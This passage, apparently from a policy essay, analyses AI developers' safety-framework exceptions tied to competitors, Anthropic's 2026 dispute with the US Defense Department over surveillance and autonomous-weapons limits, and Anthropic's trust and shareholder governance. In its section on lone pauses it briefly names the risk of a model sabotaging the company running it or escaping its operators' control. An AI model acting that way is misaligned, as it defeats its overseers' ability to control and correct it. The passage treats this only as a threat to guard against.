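The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the policy under which it tests models for severe risks, has a similar exception. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable protections. It must first rigorously confirm this and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the adjustment, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information that supports this claim.

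These conditions are better than those in Anthropic's version 2.0, mainly because they set a minimum. OpenAI cannot cite a rival's weak safeguards and then adopt weaker ones. The public announcement would also let outsiders examine the claim soon after OpenAI made it. But OpenAI still assesses both the rival's safeguards and its own, and a group of internal advisers makes recommendations to its leadership. There is also no common scale for safeguards. One company may have better filters against misuse and another better protection against theft, so OpenAI could choose the comparison that favors it.

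The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework described some precautions as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would protect society only if all the relevant developers adopted them. It said that Google's own adoption might depend on whether others did the same. It named no particular event that would release Google and no procedure for announcing a decision not to follow a recommendation. This resembles the structure that Anthropic chose a year later, but without the appendix. Because these precautions are only recommendations, Google can omit them without invoking an exception.

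Of the three, OpenAI's clause is the easiest to check, because OpenAI has stated a promise and must depart from it publicly. Google is more candid about the limits of one company's precautions, but an outsider might not notice when Google decided that too few others had joined.

### The dispute over version 3.0

Anthropic justified the February 2026 rewrite by arguing that risk depends on the whole industry. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that it would not help anyone if Anthropic stopped training models, and that one-sided commitments made little sense while competitors raced ahead. Anthropic argued in the policy that if careful developers stopped and careless ones continued, the developers with "the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research.

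Karnofsky thought the old policy was doing harm even before it forced a pause. Declaring that a model had crossed the next threshold could have been extremely damaging to Anthropic, so he saw enormous pressure to find that it had not. He didn't think the company had judged its models unreasonably, but he wanted to remove the temptation. He also thought some required safeguards were unattainable. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the higher thresholds within about two years, and in his view no company could secure its models against the best state hackers by then without something close to a pause, possibly lasting years. Staff facing such a target might waste effort on long shots instead of making smaller improvements.

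Karnofsky also doubted that a pause would alarm anyone. A company may go through a long period when it can neither show that its models are safe nor convince others that they are dangerous. Anthropic adopted Level 3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. Nine months later, after a large randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that paused in those circumstances might look deluded, and Karnofsky expected some rivals to treat its absence as an opportunity.

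Critics answered that Anthropic had presented the policy as a restraint on itself, regardless of what the footnotes allowed. Zvi reproduced an exchange in which someone complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions were "very clear", quoted the sentence containing the promise, and called such criticism lazy. After the rewrite, Hubinger explained that he had meant only that the text stated where the lines were, not that they would never move. This accurately describes the document, but it does not answer the complaint, because someone who wants to know whether a company will pause needs to know whether it will stop at those lines when it reaches them.

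Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong and had recalled the employees' assurances in a comment there, thought the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it. But he thought people should still hold the company responsible for breaking a promise it had benefited from. Others said that people had made career decisions based on the promise. Karnofsky accepted that this was probably partly true, but had seen few specific accounts of who had promised what and who had relied on it. He said he had begun pressing for the change in February 2025. Although the policy was easy to amend on paper, changing it took a year of internal argument, so the old commitment did have some force inside the company.

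Williams and Freund first reacted negatively but came to a cautiously positive view. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they agreed that the collective action problem was real. They valued the new public list of safety goals and the risk reports, which cover some models that the company uses only internally. But they noted that Anthropic would still mostly be judging its own work, and that it could have promised more without waiting for anyone else, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or a board vote before releasing models above a certain level. They also argued that if only collective action can work, as the company claimed, Anthropic should have been pressing harder for regulation.

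They also worried that other companies could cite Anthropic's example to weaken their own promises without adding the new reports. Eleven other companies had adopted similar frameworks since 2023, many of them modeled on Anthropic's.

Zvi was harsher, though he credited Anthropic for standing up to the Pentagon in a separate dispute over the use of its models. He concluded that the company now had only intentions, and that rivals' conduct could become a "universal excuse" for going ahead whenever stopping was expensive. He also noticed a change that talk of competition can hide: the old exception applied when a rival had reached a threshold or was about to, whereas Anthropic was now prepared to reach one first.

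He also promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at real cost. The six-week delay it announced in November 2026 is some evidence against his prediction. But six weeks is short, and Anthropic's delays are voluntary, so it can stop them whenever it chooses.

### What a lone pause can achieve

Whether one company's pause accomplishes anything depends on the kind of danger. Suppose four companies offer equally capable models, and the fear is that a terrorist will use one to design a weapon. Anthropic's argument is strong if three of the models have weak safeguards, because the terrorist can use any of those, and withdrawing the fourth prevents almost nothing.

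The argument for releasing a company from its commitments when competitors don't match them is weaker for dangers that each company creates separately, such as a model sabotaging the company that runs it or escaping its operators' control. Suppose four companies each have an independent 5% chance of causing such a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 18.5%. If one company pauses and the others continue, that chance falls to 14.3%, so pausing alone removes most of the risk that company adds.

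The pause might also make the others more reckless as they compete for the customers and researchers the pausing company gives up. In this example, the benefit disappears if the risk from each of the remaining three rises from 5% to about 6.6%. That could happen, but showing that it would requires evidence about those rivals beyond the fact that they compete. Anthropic lists both kinds of danger in its policy, weapons that users might build and sabotage by the models themselves, but does not distinguish between them when it argues for dropping the promise.

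The harm from a pause also depends on its length. A company that stopped for years would probably lose its best researchers and its influence on regulation, as Anthropic fears. A delay of a few weeks to repair a security flaw is unlikely to cause either loss, and a company with a lead of several months could delay for part of that time without falling behind. The original promise set no maximum length, which made the worst case very damaging. Anthropic could have kept a duty to pause for a limited period and made only a longer pause depend on what competitors do.

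A pause can also work by persuading others. Williams and Freund thought a pause would have credibly signaled that Anthropic considered the risks serious, because it would have cost money. They expected that a risk report describing unacceptable danger and then justifying a release anyway would not provoke the same reaction. Karnofsky objected that a costly signal may still fail if the company cannot show what it is afraid of, and that the leader in a race is more credible when it proposes that everyone stop. Both views could be right at different times, since a company with alarming test results to publish is much more likely to be believed than one that has merely failed to prove its model safe.

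### How companies can release one another

Clauses about competitors become more dangerous when several companies have them. Suppose four companies have each promised strong safeguards, with an exception if a rival is about to release a dangerous model without them. All four are keeping the promise. Company A then hears that Company B is close to a release and wrongly concludes that B's safeguards are weak, so A lowers its own safeguards and releases first. B now faces a rival without comparable safeguards, so the exception allows B to lower its own, and C and D can do the same, all without anyone breaking a promise. If B does so, A's mistake also becomes harder to detect, because B's safeguards are now as weak as A believed.

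The risk rises with the number of companies, because a single error can release them all. If each of the four has a 10% chance of making such an error in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 34% in the first year and 72% over three years. Deliberate exaggeration would have the same effect. A company under financial pressure also has a reason to believe the worst about its rivals.

The details of a clause determine how far the safeguards fall. Suppose safeguards could be scored, all four companies start at 100, and A wrongly scores B at 60. With no minimum, as in Anthropic's version 2.0, A might drop to 50, B might then drop to 40, and the process could continue. Under OpenAI's rule that it must remain more protective than the rival it cites, A can go no lower than 61. The others can then fall only to 62, since they must stay above A. The minimum stops the spiral, but one mistake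 has still lowered the safeguards by nearly 40 points.

OpenAI's other safeguard, which requires it to confirm what a rival has done, makes the first error less likely. An exception that applies only after a rival's release is better in this respect than one that covers a rival who is merely "on track", because outsiders can test a released model. Confirmation helps less once the process has begun, because every later company can point to a real release. Each may also conclude, correctly, that lowering its own safeguards adds little to a risk that has already risen.

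If every company instead adopted Anthropic's current appendix, the commitments would be hard to bring into force. Each company would have a duty to match the others if all of them had strong safeguards and could show it. But if none did and no company had a clear lead, none would have a duty to delay, and each could wait for the rest. Some company would have to adopt expensive safeguards voluntarily and demonstrate them convincingly before the commitments bound anyone. Anthropic said it intended to invest in such demonstrations. Under the version 2 arrangement, the companies would have started with strong safeguards and needed an event to release them, so the safeguards would have stayed in place if no one acted.

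### A trigger that runs the other way

In its Charter, a statement of principles published in 2018, OpenAI also promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. It made this promise because it worried that the last stage of AGI development might become a race with no time for precautions. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

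This promise would prevent the situation that the other clauses assume. Two careful companies close to the same goal would combine their efforts, and neither would have to cut its testing short to stay ahead. The promise also applies when it is most valuable, since a few months of extra caution may matter most in the last stage of a race.

Its terms are hard to test, however. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. People could in principle measure this, though they would argue about which work to include and what counts as outperforming. The two-year forecast is more precise than anything in Anthropic's appendix. Independent forecasters could estimate the probability, and OpenAI could commit to accepting their median. But the Charter gives that forecast only as an example and doesn't say who should make it.

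A greater difficulty is that OpenAI would have to decide that a competitor shared its values and took safety seriously, and would then have to give up its own business. If it judged the same competitor careless, it could keep competing, and its 2025 framework might even allow it to lower its safeguards. It therefore has a financial interest in judging the competitor careless under both commitments. The words "before we do" also let OpenAI avoid stepping aside, because if it was level with its rival, or believed it was, it could say that the rival was not ahead.

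It is also unclear what assistance would involve. OpenAI might share research, lend computing power or send staff, but the other company would have to accept. OpenAI's investors could object to giving away what they had paid for, and antitrust regulators might investigate an agreement between two large competitors to stop competing. The Charter left all of this to later agreements, which the companies would have to negotiate when each had the most to lose. A more reliable version would have set the terms in advance, in a signed contract with a second developer, and had an outside panel decide when the trigger had occurred.

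## Limits on military and surveillance use when the government is the customer

A contract gives a company's promise some protection, but the other party can still press the company to drop it. Anthropic's terms for military use of its Claude models prohibited two uses. In early 2026 the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, demanded that Anthropic lift both prohibitions. The department could punish a refusal in ways that no ordinary customer could.

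### The two restrictions

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Defense Department gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. According to the undisputed facts in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its ordinary ones and allowed offensive cyber operations, for example. But they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets with no human involved. Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing either limit.

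In the fall of 2025, the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a department platform. The department asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put similar wording into all its AI contracts.

Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, gave a different reason for each restriction in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defense, but thought current AI was too unreliable to run them. He objected to domestic surveillance on principle. The government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. A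 contract that allowed every lawful use would also allow this. The weapons restriction could lapse once AI was reliable enough, although Anthropic named no test for that, while the surveillance restriction would become unnecessary only if the law changed.

The department denied that it wanted either. The German broadcaster DW reported that its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said mass surveillance of Americans was illegal. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted him as saying that permission for all lawful purposes would stop Anthropic from "jeopardizing critical military operations". Under Secretary Emil Michael, who led the negotiations, was alarmed by a December 2025 meeting at which, by his account, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call them in real time for an exception. Later, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Anthropic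 assured the department that it had no objection, but Michael said the episode made him doubt that the software would keep working.

The department and Anthropic disagreed about who would decide future cases that neither could predict. The department said it had no interest in the uses it wanted permission for, and Anthropic said that, as far as it knew, the limits it wanted to keep had never slowed the military's use of Claude.

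### The refusal and the designation

On February 24, 2026, Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier whose products might compromise its systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private production, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei pointed out that the first threat treated Claude as a danger to national security and the second as essential to it.

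The department then proposed new wording. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that it came with "legalese that would allow those safeguards to be disregarded at will". If that description is accurate, the department was offering to keep the safeguards in writing but add an exit condition it could invoke whenever it liked. Amodei rejected the proposal on February 26.

The next afternoon, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Defense Department six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic. The formal notice arrived on March 4. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei a revised contract and wrote that they were "very close here".

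Other developers were more accommodating. Elon Musk's company xAI had already accepted the "all lawful" standard for classified work, and OpenAI announced an agreement within hours of the break with Anthropic. OpenAI's contract also allowed all lawful purposes but barred the department from using the models to direct autonomous weapons wherever law or department policy required human control. After criticism, OpenAI added a ban on intentionally using its models for domestic surveillance of Americans.

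OpenAI's weapons clause gives it a contractual claim if the department breaks existing rules, but adds no restrictions beyond them, and the department writes some of those rules itself. OpenAI said the contract referred to the rules as they stood at signing, so later changes would not weaken it. OpenAI also relied on technical safeguards that it would control. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called this "safety theater". Still, the safeguards gave OpenAI a protection that Anthropic lacked. Anthropic had the broader prohibition, but it could neither monitor nor block what the military did with Claude.

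### What the refusal cost

Anthropic could afford to lose the agreement itself, which was worth at most $100 million a year. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) put the company's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion. Anthropic was much smaller when it refused, but by Amodei's account it had already given up several hundred million dollars to cut off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party.

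Hegseth's ban on contractors was a much bigger threat. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about working with it, and one partner switched to a rival's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cost it 50% to 100% of its revenue from defense contractors and similar clients, and reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". The government did not rebut these figures, but Anthropic had produced them to persuade a judge to act. A preliminary injunction on March 26 limited the damage before anyone could check them.

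In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) reassured Anthropic's customers that the designation left the "vast majority" of them unaffected, because the formal letter covered only Claude's use as a direct part of the department's contracts. The letter was narrower than Hegseth's post, so the size of the loss depended on whether contractors followed the letter or the post.

Fortune (2026) reported that by June the department had also moved at least two-thirds of its own AI workflows off Anthropic's models.

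The department made it expensive to keep a promise, which is the opposite of what an exit fee does. In the earlier worked example, the cost of keeping the promise depended only on chance, but a powerful customer can deliberately raise that cost after the company has made the promise.

### Two courts, two answers

The department had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9. In California, Lin ruled mostly for Anthropic on August 27. The statute in that case concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system, and Lin found that Anthropic's conduct did not fit the definition. Anthropic had shown that it could not access, change or shut down a model once the department had installed it. The government stopped claiming that Anthropic could do so and argued instead that a future version might arrive with hidden changes.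 But the department and its cloud providers test each version before using it.

Lin also concluded that the stated reasons were a pretext. Michael had written the risk assessment while he was negotiating with Anthropic, although the department's rules assigned that task to its intelligence under secretary. He finished it one business day after Hegseth announced the result. In Lin's view, the department was punishing Anthropic for criticizing it publicly, which violated the First Amendment. She also found that Hegseth had no authority to bar contractors from unrelated dealings with the company.

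The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, considered a 2018 law with a broader definition. In April it refused to suspend the designation while it heard the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interfering with the military's AI supply during an active conflict.

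On September 25 the court upheld the designation by two to one. The news site Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior when it trains each version, and the majority thought this could count as manipulating the product even if the company's intentions were noble. The majority also found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions on AI regulation.

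Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read the law as covering deceptive and subversive acts, but not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its restrictions. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would also have to accept the department's demands or risk the same label.

The two courts therefore disagreed about what Anthropic was punished for. Lin's ruling protects a company that defends its limits in public, though the company may still lose the sale. Under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, a company that openly insists on a limit the department considers unacceptable can also lose its place in the military supply chain. Neither court said the department had to buy Claude on Anthropic's terms.

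The designation under the 2018 law remains in force. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, reported that the department can keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defense work. On October 13 Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not announced a decision by late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

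### Policies that changed without a trigger

OpenAI and Google had both dropped military restrictions earlier, with much less trouble. Each had published its restriction as a company policy, and neither said that a particular event had released it from that policy.

| | OpenAI, January 2024 | Google, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Before | Usage policy banned "military and warfare" and, separately, weapons development | AI principles listed applications Google would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms |
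| After | No general military ban, but users still may not use the service to harm people or to develop or use weapons | No list, but a commitment to human oversight and to widely accepted principles of international law and human rights |
| Reason given | Simpler rules, and room for national security work that fits OpenAI's mission | Global competition over AI, which Google said democracies should lead |
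| Notice | A note on the policy page said the update made the rules clearer | A blog post on the day announced new principles |

OpenAI removed its general ban on military use on January 10, and The Intercept reported the change two days later. OpenAI then said it was already working with a Pentagon research agency on cybersecurity tools, and that it had been unclear whether the old ban allowed this. The complaint was reasonable, because the ban was broad enough to cover harmless projects. But OpenAI could have solved the problem by announcing an exception for defensive work in advance. Removing the general ban also allowed much other military work that does not involve weapons, and users who read only the note would not have known.

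Google adopted its pledge in 2018, after thousands of employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage, so the pledge was partly a settlement with its own staff. Google had written that the list might evolve as it gained experience, which would cover almost any later change. When it removed the list, the president of the Alphabet Workers Union complained that Google had not consulted employees or the public. Google's explanation also did not account well for what had changed, because countries were already competing over AI in 2018.

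The companies could change these policies overnight because nobody else had to agree. Changing a contract requires the other party's agreement, but this gave Anthropic's restrictions limited protection because the other party was the department, which wanted them gone. The people the restrictions protected, such as Americans whose records the government might collect, were not parties to the contract and could not have objected if Anthropic had given way. Anthropic had already given up most of its other restrictions in the same negotiations. The last two remained because Anthropic was willing to accept the consequences of keeping them.

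Still, the contract affected how an exit could happen. The department had to ask for the change, and Anthropic had to answer by a deadline while the public watched. If Anthropic had agreed, people would have known what it had given up and when. By contrast, a company can edit its policy page before any particular sale is at stake, and the edit changes the rules for every future customer at once.

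A company that wants a contract to hold it to a promise has to make that promise to someone who wants it kept, as DeepMind's founders tried to do when they sold their company to Google. Anthropic had made its general promise to pause development only in a policy, not a contract, and it withdrew that promise in the same month that it refused the department.

### Who should set the limits

Many people who dislike how the department treated Anthropic may still think that elected governments should make these decisions. Voters can replace a president and Congress can change the law, but the public can't vote out a company's chief executive. An army also can't easily plan if each supplier sets its own code of conduct. Thayer (2026) made this practical argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank. He objected to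 the uncertainty created when a supplier of critical technology "reserves control over lawful military uses", though he accepted that a company may criticize the government and decline its business.

Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that Anthropic's lawyer said the government can decline to buy Claude if it does not meet the government's needs. Hegseth had told Amodei that he had many other vendors to choose from, and Amodei had offered to help move the department's work to one of them. Anthropic and Thayer are closer on this point than they appear, since both accept that the government and the company may end their relationship. The remaining dispute is whether the government may also impose penalties beyond ending the contract.

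The answer is weaker if the department has no other supplier. If every leading developer refused to support autonomous weapons, their combined refusals would come close to the veto Hegseth complained about, and the objection would be much stronger, although Congress could still respond with legislation. In 2026, however, the department had other suppliers.

Anthropic's two restrictions also need separate defenses. A manufacturer that says its product is too unreliable to control weapons is mostly giving the buyer technical information, and it may know more than the buyer about how the product fails. The restriction on surveillance is harder to defend this way. Anthropic did warn that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its users intended, but it mainly objected that the law permits too much. Opponents can reply that Congress should fix the law. Until Congress does,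 a company that refuses to help is limiting only its own product, and the government can still use another.

The weakest part of Anthropic's position was the reported suggestion that officers should call the company for an exception. That would have left a private company to decide whether to grant one during a military operation. Under a better contract, the parties would agree on every permitted use before signing, and the company would guarantee service for a fixed handover period if the relationship broke down. Amodei's offer to keep Claude available during a transition partly provided for such a handover.

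The government can also override a supplier's limits. If Hegseth had carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, and the courts had allowed it, Anthropic would have had to provide Claude without the restrictions. A company that promises not to sell for a certain use therefore cannot guarantee that the law will never compel it to supply.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic had to explain these risks in its prospectus when it prepared to list its shares. It warned that the president's order and the designation might cause "material revenue losses or business disruptions" (Business Standard, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships*, 2026). It also described how the Commerce Department separately restricted exports of two of its models in June, which led Anthropic to disable them for all customers to comply. The government later lifted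 those restrictions, but Anthropic warned that something similar could happen again.

*Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the prospectus also warns that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends. Customers might delay purchases, go elsewhere or demand extra protection in their contracts. These losses would be hard to measure, because customers who decide not to buy seldom explain why.

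Investors may also pay less for shares in a company that turns down revenue on principle. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* suggested that some would discount the stock because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, especially if disputes like this one drew attention to that status. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) discloses the balancing duty that comes with the status, but Mowshowitz thought the prospectus as a whole played down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Stockholders who bought after these warnings will find it hard to argue that Anthropic hid what its restrictions could cost them, but the warnings do not oblige Anthropic to keep the restrictions.

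## Votes that can rewrite a mission

Stockholders cannot make Anthropic keep its two restrictions, but they may get to vote on something more basic, the company's certificate of incorporation.

### How a company changes its certificate

To amend a Delaware company's certificate of incorporation, the directors must first adopt a resolution that sets out the new wording and declares it advisable. The stockholders then vote, and the amendment ordinarily passes if holders of a majority of all outstanding votes approve it. Not voting therefore has the same effect as voting no.

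Stockholders cannot propose the amendment themselves. Even holders of 99% of the votes have to persuade the board to propose it, or replace the directors with people who will. In most companies, stockholders can replace the directors in an annual meeting or two. They can't if a trust elects most of the board, and the directors the trust chose can protect the mission by never proposing to change it.

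If an amendment would harm the rights of one class of shares, that class votes on it separately, even if its shares normally have no vote. In the earlier example, the founders cast 200 of the 290 votes, so they can pass most amendments alone once the board has proposed them. But to cut the dividends on the 90 ordinary shares, they need the agreement of holders of at least 46 of those shares. Deleting a sentence about safety would not trigger a separate vote, because it takes nothing from the ordinary shares in particular.

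A company that wants stronger protection for its mission can write a higher voting threshold into its certificate. Under Delaware law, if the certificate requires 80% of the votes to change the mission, lowering that threshold also takes 80%. Otherwise a bare majority could lower the threshold first and then change the mission.

### Becoming a PBC and ceasing to be one

Delaware originally made it very hard for an existing company to become a public benefit corporation (PBC) and somewhat easier for a PBC to convert back. It has since relaxed both rules.

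| Period | Approval needed to become a PBC | Approval needed to stop being one |
|---|---|---|
| From 2013 | 90% of each class of shares, including nonvoting shares | Two thirds of each class, including nonvoting shares |
| From 2015 | Two thirds of the shares entitled to vote | Two thirds of the shares entitled to vote |
| From 2020 | A majority, as for other amendments | A majority, as for other amendments |

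The 90% rule protected investors in an ordinary company who might not want its directors to start weighing other interests against theirs. Shareholders who voted against the change could also demand that the company buy their shares at a price set by a court. Hardly any large listed company could have reached 90%, because so many small investors never vote. In 2020 lawmakers abolished both the special thresholds and this buyout right.

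This made it easier for established companies to become PBCs, but also for existing PBCs to give up the status. Suppose a PBC's stockholders have 1,000 votes. Under the two-thirds rule, 334 votes were enough to keep the status. Stockholders who want to keep it now need 500, unless the company's certificate sets a higher threshold. Anyone relying on a company's PBC status should check the certificate for one.

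A private company can drop its benefit corporation status with little public attention. Elon Musk's xAI began as a benefit corporation in Nevada in 2023 and had ended that status by May 2024, but CNBC reported the change only in August 2025, after reporters learned of it from state records. Nevada's rules, not Delaware's, governed the vote, but the threshold probably mattered less than the small number of owners, because a few people who agree can meet almost any threshold.

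There is no reliable count of how often PBCs convert back to conventional corporations. Each conversion is one of many amendments that companies file with a state, and a private company has little reason to publicize it. A short list of known cases is therefore weak evidence that companies keep the status.

### The trustees and their directors

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust adds a protection that does not depend on PBC status. Four of its five trustee seats were filled when the company listed. Lichtenberg described the trustees: Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. None of them is known mainly for work on AI safety. Mowshowitz thought the trust looked like "a good governance body, not an AI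 safety body".

The trustees appoint new trustees by majority vote after notifying the board's Nominating and Governance Committee, according to Zinner (2026) in *Anthropic After the IPO*. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, noted that Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, sits on that committee. A founder therefore hears about candidates in advance, though notice doesn't give her a veto. Trustees serve one-year terms and can be reappointed indefinitely. Short terms make it easy to replace a trustee who has lost interest, but may also help a majority drop one who disagrees.

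The trustees have no financial stake in the company, so they lack an obvious reason to favor profit, but they also have no particular reason to do the job well. In *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI law at the University of Texas, called choosing the trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders helped select the first trustees, which Frazier thought might help preserve the mission or might raise doubts about their independence.

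Trustees influence the company mainly through the board. Since February 2026 they have had the right to elect four of its seven directors, up from three of five. They can also remove the directors they elected, but they cannot give them orders, because a director's legal duties are to the company. If the trustees wanted Anthropic to hold back a model, they would need four directors who agreed and were willing to overrule the chief executive. Frazier had seen nothing in the prospectus that explicitly required the company to leave such a decision to the board.

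Four of seven is also a thin majority, which the trust lacked in early October 2026. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, counted three directors elected by the trust: Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan. Stockholders had elected another three: Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and the investor Yasmin Razavi. The trust's fourth seat had been vacant since Jay Kreps resigned in May. Dario Amodei, as chief executive, would normally have broken a tie between the two groups. The trustees may have been looking for the right person, but they had lacked the majority the design depends on for about five months.

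Earlier certificates put another limit on that majority. On certain matters listed in a confidential agreement, Anthropic needed the approval of either 61% of its directors or the one director elected by holders of preferred stock, the kind of share that private investors usually buy. Three directors of five make 60%, and four of seven make about 57%, so the trust's directors could not approve those matters without at least one other director, though they could still vote a proposal down. The September 2026 certificate omitted this rule. According to Zinner, the final prospectus requires an extra approval for one of the trust's four seats. If that approval were refused, the trust could fill only three seats by its own choice.

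The trust also has a right to information. Anthropic must warn it before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. loops presumed the purpose was to let the trust prevent the action through its directors. This right could be quite valuable, because the power to replace directors is of little use if trustees learn of a decision after the company has carried it out.

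### The override before the listing

Morley and colleagues described the stockholders' power to override the trustees as "a kind of failsafe", and the trust itself as a "modest experiment". The supermajority needed for an override was to grow as Anthropic gained experience with the trust and as its technology became more powerful. Investors could therefore override the trustees most easily while the trust was new, and less easily later, when the trustees' decisions would matter more.

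The figures come from Longterm Wiki, an online reference work that ran automated checks against an earlier certificate. The threshold began at 75% of the voting power and later rose to 85%. One check dates the rise to November 2024 and another to November 2025. That voting power excluded the trust's own shares and a type of non-voting preferred stock. The wiki also describes a second route, which depended on the consent of particular groups of stockholders. After the rise, this route involved the approval of 75% of the voting common stock held by the founders.

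By September 2026 the override was no longer in the certificate. loops found only a procedure for converting the trust's special stock into ordinary stock, which required the trust's consent and supermajorities of several classes. loops concluded that any way to remove the trust against its will had to be in the trust agreement. The location matters because the board must propose any change to the certificate, and the trust elects most of the board. A separate agreement can let stockholders bypass those directors.

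Outsiders could not read that agreement at the time. As late as October 22, *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reported that the trust's governing terms were undisclosed. Anthropic filed its registration statement four days later. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) listed the trust and founder agreements among the exhibits. Anthropic had therefore pointed to the trust as a safeguard for about three years without publishing the terms on which stockholders could remove it.

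### Who can block an override

At an 85% threshold, holders of more than 15% of the votes can block an override. Whether a particular group holds that many depends on which shares count.

Suppose a company has 10,000 shares. Seven founders own 195 shares each, which is just under 2% apiece and 1,365 shares together. Two large business partners own 2,800, and everyone else owns 5,835. All the stockholders except the founders want to remove the trustees.

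| | Every share has a vote | The partners' shares have no vote |
|---|---|---|
| Total votes | 10,000 | 7,200 |
| Founders' votes | 1,365 (13.7%) | 1,365 (19.0%) |
| Votes for removal | 8,635 (86.4%) | 5,835 (81.0%) |
| Result at 85% | Removal succeeds | Founders block it |
| Result at 75% | Removal succeeds | Removal succeeds |

Excluding the partners' shares gives the founders a veto without their having to buy shares or persuade anyone. But it also lowers the number of votes needed for an override from 8,500 to 6,120, or about 61% of the company's shares. The partners also lose the ability to block a removal, which they could easily have done with 28% of the votes.

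The 28% figure is realistic. Zinner reported that Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic and Google 13.4% after the listing, all in shares without a general vote. The founders held less than in the example. Lichtenberg reported that each had about 240 million shares, and that 846.8 million shares made up about 5% of the company, so each founder owned about 1.4% and all seven about 10%. With Amazon's and Google's shares excluded from the vote, the founders would have had roughly 14% of the votes, slightly too few to block.

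The 846.8 million shares belong to a charitable fund that Anthropic created, and they have no general vote either. Leaving them out as well brings the founders to just under 15%. Dario Amodei also votes the shares of two charities, under agreements the charities cannot revoke. Even a small holding of this kind could give the founders a veto. These calculations are only illustrative, because the real rule may count votes differently, for example by requiring separate majorities of different share classes.

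Turnout can matter just as much after a company lists. If the threshold applies to all outstanding votes and the owners of a fifth of them do not vote, the trustees would keep their positions even if everyone else voted against them, because the opposition would reach only 80%.

### What the listing changed

Anthropic's founders control 50.1% of general stockholder votes through a single share issued to a company they jointly own. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*, their combined stake would have given them only a limited voice without special voting shares. Each of Anthropic's five classes of common stock now votes on different terms.

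| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on |
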